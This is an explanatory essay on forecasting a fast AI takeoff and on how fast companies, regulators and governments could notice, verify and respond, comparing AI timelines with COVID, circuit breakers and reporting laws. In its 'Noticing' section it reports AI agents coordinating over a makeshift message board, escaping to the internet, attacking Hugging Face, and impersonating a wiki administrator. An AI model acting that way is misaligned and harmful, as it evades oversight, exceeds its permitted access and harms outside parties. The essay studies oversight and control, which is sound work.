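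Precursors can also show which part of a forecast went wrong. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra put the median date for transformative AI at 2050, after estimating how much computation it would need. According to a retrospective quoted in the LessWrong discussion of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, she and Davidson came close on how much companies would spend and how cheap computation would become. But they expected algorithms to improve by 30% a year, and they actually improved by about 200%. Over five years, those rates compound to a 4-fold gain and a 240-fold gain. Cotra had relied mainly on a study of image recognition, where efficiency had improved much more slowly.

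Precursors, the events expected before a takeoff, have two weaknesses as a test of forecasts. Predictions about them are rarely independent, so ten correct ones can provide only as much evidence as two or three independent ones. Many forecasts are also conditional. The AI Futures Project now predicts what will happen if development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so a deliberate slowdown would leave its dates untested.

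The best precursors of a takeoff in weeks would be ones about which believers and doubters make different predictions. In the basic growth model, a four-week takeoff can begin only once software efficiency is doubling every week or so. Someone who expects such a takeoff in 2028 should therefore be willing to predict how short the doubling time will be by the end of 2027. Byrnes could reasonably refuse, because he forecasts a new kind of algorithm, and the progress of language models wouldn't test that forecast.

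## How fast institutions can respond

A correct forecast of how fast software will be improving by the end of 2027 would help only if somebody acted on it in time. To respond to a takeoff, people have to notice it, check that it is real, decide what to do and carry out the decision. Recent cases suggest roughly how much of this they could do during a takeoff lasting 7, 30 or 365 days.

### Noticing

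A company can miss an internal problem for a long time if nobody is looking for it. Anthropic runs classifiers, programs that stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the classifiers didn't cover those chats from May 2025 to April 2026. Anthropic disclosed the gap in its risk report of 14 August 2026. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company hadn't noticed it earlier.

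Staff would notice a takeoff much sooner than they would notice a missing filter, because they would be working with the models every day. Outsiders might not notice until something went wrong. On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, announced that it had detected an autonomous attack on its systems. Days later OpenAI revealed that its own models were responsible (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*). About 1,200 OpenAI agents were supposed to be taking security tests separately, but they coordinated over a makeshift message board, got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face.

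That attack became public quickly because its victim had a reason to disclose it. In another incident, OpenAI agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it to exchange messages about their tasks. By 26 May they were impersonating its administrator, but the public learned of the incident only in September. Moody (2026) writes in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* that OpenAI seems to have known for months. A takeoff could likewise stay hidden if it harmed nobody outside the company at first.

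The tests that might reveal a takeoff are also getting less useful. Anthropic's models already score close to the maximum on the company's best task-based tests of automated research, so further improvement barely shows. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) warned in November of the same difficulty with publicly available models.

### Checking

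Anthropic has set itself an early warning threshold for automated research. As Cotra explains, the company crosses it when its models' capabilities improve at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the reason. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its models as of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. This finding became public on 5 November, 113 days after that date.

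Anthropic's own report came out after the first 30 days. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company saw signs of acceleration but was not slowing development broadly. In the public version, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa points out that Anthropic was less sure in the private version, where it also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private report's leading indicators. METR's assessment and the publication process took the remaining 83 days.

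Anthropic suspected in August what the public learned in November. A regulator with access to the private report could have known much sooner, so 113 days isn't the shortest time possible. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was a smaller check that relied only on Anthropic's internal report, but it still appeared 67 days after the public version of the report.

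People can also disagree about whether a company has crossed a threshold that depends on judgement. In early November, Anthropic said in the filing for its stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra thought METR's evidence showed that Anthropic had already met it.

Other companies might take longer than Anthropic to reveal an acceleration. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, credits Anthropic with voluntarily publishing a lot of information, some of it alarming. After METR's assessment, he endorsed the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic. A subpoena could get around the redactions, but it would also take time.

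The law sets much shorter deadlines, but for other kinds of event. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on advanced AI, gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" after discovering it, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The EU's AI Act requires makers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. Companies can show that they comply by following a code of practice, which sets these limits:

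- two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious security breach, such as the theft of a model
- ten days for a death
- 15 days for other serious harm

All these deadlines are short enough for a 30-day takeoff, and some are short enough for a 7-day one. But a takeoff might not count as an incident. SB 53 covers injuries caused by stolen or uncontrolled models, for example, and models that deceive their developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. If a company's AI systems made years of progress in a week without doing anything of this kind, the company would have no incident to report.

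SB 53 also requires large developers to send California summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The summaries are due every three months unless the developer specifies another reasonable schedule. On the three-month schedule, a 30-day takeoff has a 67% chance of beginning and ending between two summaries, and a 7-day takeoff has a 92% chance. Chan and colleagues find that current reporting rules either don't cover research inside companies well enough or don't specify what companies should measure.

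### Deciding

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, worries that AI is moving too fast for political institutions. He compares them to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to say hello to another tree.

The EU's AI Act took 1,198 days to become law, from the European Commission's proposal in April 2021 to August 2024. Most of its duties for high-risk AI systems, such as those that help employers choose whom to hire, were due to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them. The postponement became law eight months later, six days before the deadline, and the duties now start in December 2027 and August 2028 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026).

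Ordinary lawmaking is slow partly because it gives people time to object, so an emergency is a better comparison for a fast AI takeoff. The World Health Organization learned of a cluster of pneumonia cases in Wuhan on 31 December 2019. China locked down the city 23 days later. The WHO's emergency committee was divided when it first met, and the organisation declared an international emergency 30 days after learning of the cases. Italy announced a national lockdown after 69 days and Britain after 83. Britain's parliament then passed the Coronavirus Act within six days of its introduction, helped by a bill that officials had already drafted for an influenza pandemic.

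Even at this pace, a 30-day takeoff would have ended on the day the WHO declared COVID-19 an emergency. By March, governments could also see how full Italy's hospitals were, and they had plenty of experience with epidemics, whereas nobody has experience with a takeoff.

Governments can act faster when their goal is narrower. In 2026 OpenAI limited the preview of its GPT-5.6 model to "trusted partners" at the US government's request, so that the model's capabilities could be assessed before public release. The government had earlier told Anthropic to restrict access to two models, according to *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026). But limiting a model's release doesn't stop a company from using it for its own research, which is what would drive a takeoff.

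In a 365-day takeoff, a slow response might come early enough. Suppose outsiders take 113 days to confirm what is happening and governments take 30 more to decide. If the takeoff makes software a thousand times as efficient and follows the basic growth model with r at 2, software will be only 2.6 times as efficient by day 143. Most of the gain comes in the last 30 days, when efficiency rises from about 80 to 1,000 times its starting level. A 30-day takeoff, however, would be over long before day 143. If the company reported the 30-day takeoff on day 15, software would be 3.8 times as efficient, but governments would have only 15 days left to decide and act.

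### Acting on rules set beforehand

Stock exchanges have to deal with changes that are too fast for any committee to respond to. On 19 October 1987, US share prices fell by more than a fifth. The exchanges then introduced circuit breakers, rules that halt trading automatically after a large fall. Under the current rules, all US share trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% below the previous day's close, for another 15 minutes at 13%, and for the rest of the day at 20%. The two shorter halts don't apply near the end of the day. The circuit breakers stopped trading four times in March 2020, the first time within five minutes of the market's opening.

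Automatic rules can respond to a market crash before anyone understands it. During the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, an automatic mechanism in Chicago paused trading in an important futures contract for five seconds, and the contract's price then began to recover. US regulators published their explanation of the crash 147 days later.

Stock-market circuit breakers work because their thresholds are set in advance on a number everyone can see, and because exchanges can halt trading themselves. Anthropic's index changes too rarely to be used as a trigger for halting AI research, and no organisation can halt research at every company.

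A badly designed rule can also cause the panic it is meant to stop. In January 2016 China introduced circuit breakers that paused trading after a 5% fall and closed the market after a 7% fall. Because the two thresholds were so close together, investors hurried to sell before the market closed. The rules ended trading early on two of their first four days, and China suspended them.

| Step | Case | Time taken | Takeoffs already over by then |
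|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Anthropic's missing filters | 11 months | 7 and 30 days |
| Noticing and checking | METR's review of Anthropic's July models | 113 days | 7 and 30 days |
| Reporting | Ordinary deadline under SB 53 | 15 days from discovery | 7 days |
| Deciding | WHO emergency over COVID-19 | 30 days | 7 days, and 30 days on that day |
| Deciding | Britain's first lockdown | 83 days | 7 and 30 days |
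| Deciding | EU AI Act, from proposal to law | 1,198 days | All three |
| Acting | Circuit breaker, once prices reach the threshold | Almost none | None |

### Powers prepared in advance

In a September 2026 paper, Chan and colleagues want governments to prepare rules and powers for an intelligence explosion before one begins. The rules would restrict OpenAI and Anthropic, where some of the co-authors work.

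Chan and colleagues expect full automation to increase research labour enormously. OpenAI can generate roughly 10^13 tokens, or pieces of text, a day. On one set of AI research tasks, models used about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, though Chan and colleagues allow for a tenfold error either way. They also assume that expert-level AI will cost about as much to run as today's systems.

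They are less certain that progress would keep accelerating. For two of the three research fields behind their estimate of r, the 90% credible interval includes values below 1. The acceleration in their main calculation also takes about a year and a half, which is longer than any of the three takeoffs considered here. They still think governments must prepare, because an intelligence explosion would outpace normal policymaking.

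Their first proposal is to give governments a better view of what companies are doing. Companies would regularly report how much of their research is done by AI and how fast their algorithms are improving. They would also report how they divide research spending between staff, chips for experiments and chips for running AI researchers, which would help economists estimate r. Independent auditors could work inside the companies, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's resident inspectors do at power plants. An auditor with access to Anthropic's private estimates could have passed on a warning long before November.

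Chan and colleagues also suggest limiting how much AI capabilities may increase within a given period, which they call a "speed limit on capabilities growth" in a summary of the paper. Governments could work with data-centre operators to prepare ways of pausing particular AI research. They could also develop methods for checking that other countries are keeping to an agreement, so that no country has to rely on trust when it slows down. Chan and colleagues also recommend that governments run war games, prepare emergency plans and use AI to speed up their own work.

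These proposals would shorten every step of a response, but a speed limit would be harder to enforce than a circuit breaker. Chan and colleagues don't specify a number for the limit. METR's estimates of Anthropic's acceleration varied widely with the method, so a company near its limit could dispute the measurement.

### Anthropic's delay and waiting period

A waiting period would avoid some of this difficulty, because it limits how soon a company can use a new model rather than how good the model is. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes a US law that would include one. A company would at first have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable new model to improve future models, and a government agency could make the wait much longer. Amodei wants to prevent "full" recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors without human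 intervention or understanding.

Anthropic will try a shorter version. It will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for capabilities research, according to Lotz (2026), *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. The company has also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft. Amodei said no security incident prompted the delay and Anthropic would extend it if necessary. He called six weeks "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

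Outsiders can't easily tell how much the pause in pretraining sets Anthropic back. One commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) wondered whether the company had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the next few weeks on later stages of training anyway.

*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's estimates of how much time these measures would gain. The six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because Anthropic's other research would continue. Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. If Anthropic kept up the 14-day wait throughout a takeoff, full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later, and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. With a wait of 60 to 90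 days, the delays would be about two months and three and a half to five months, respectively. The range of possible outcomes around all these medians is wide.

Waiting periods could slow a weeks-long takeoff much more than these figures suggest. Suppose a 28-day takeoff consists of 28 daily rounds of improvement, each making software 28% more efficient. A 14-day wait between rounds would extend the takeoff to 406 days. If the company instead made four larger improvements, each taking a week, the takeoff would last 70 days with the same wait.

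But a model with a 28% gain might not count as advancing the frontier, and then the company wouldn't have to wait. Anthropic's rule is also a voluntary experiment that its competitors don't have to follow. And if a single training run took the new algorithm to superintelligence, the rule wouldn't slow the takeoff Byrnes expects.

### False alarms and slow effects

Acting early can do harm if the alarm is false. Seven weeks after a US soldier died of swine flu in February 1976, President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate the whole country. About 45 million people received the vaccine, but the epidemic never came. The government stopped the programme in December because some vaccinated people had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, which can cause paralysis.

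A pause in AI research would delay medical advances and other benefits. Chan and colleagues also warn that a government could abuse its powers by slowing every company except one it favours. Amodei considers a full pause neither feasible nor desirable, partly because it might let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. Lifland would rather pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate a slowdown with China. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the US lead.

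How many false alarms are acceptable depends on how much harm each one does. If only one alarm in seven is real, a pause is worthwhile if it would prevent more than seven times as much harm in a real takeoff as the pause itself causes. A short pause does less harm than a long one, so governments could trigger it on weaker evidence and extend it only if the evidence got stronger. They might never learn whether an alarm was false, because forecasts can change events and a successful pause would prevent the takeoff.

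Institutions may also have more time than the length of a takeoff suggests. A takeoff is over when AI is vastly superhuman, but its effects on the world could take much longer. Chan and colleagues point out that even superhuman AI would have to wait for experiments, regulators and supplies of specialised materials. In January 2020, Moderna and US government scientists settled the design of a COVID-19 vaccine two days after the virus's genome was published. The United States authorised it on 18 December, eleven months later. If a 7-day takeoff produced an AI that could design new weapons or medicines in minutes, people might still need months to make them.

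However, physical limits can slow defence more than attack. Chan and colleagues give the example of a virus, which spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each person. An AI system that attacks computers doesn't need a factory, as the attack on Hugging Face showed. Governments would get the extra months only if people could still control the AI systems after the takeoff.
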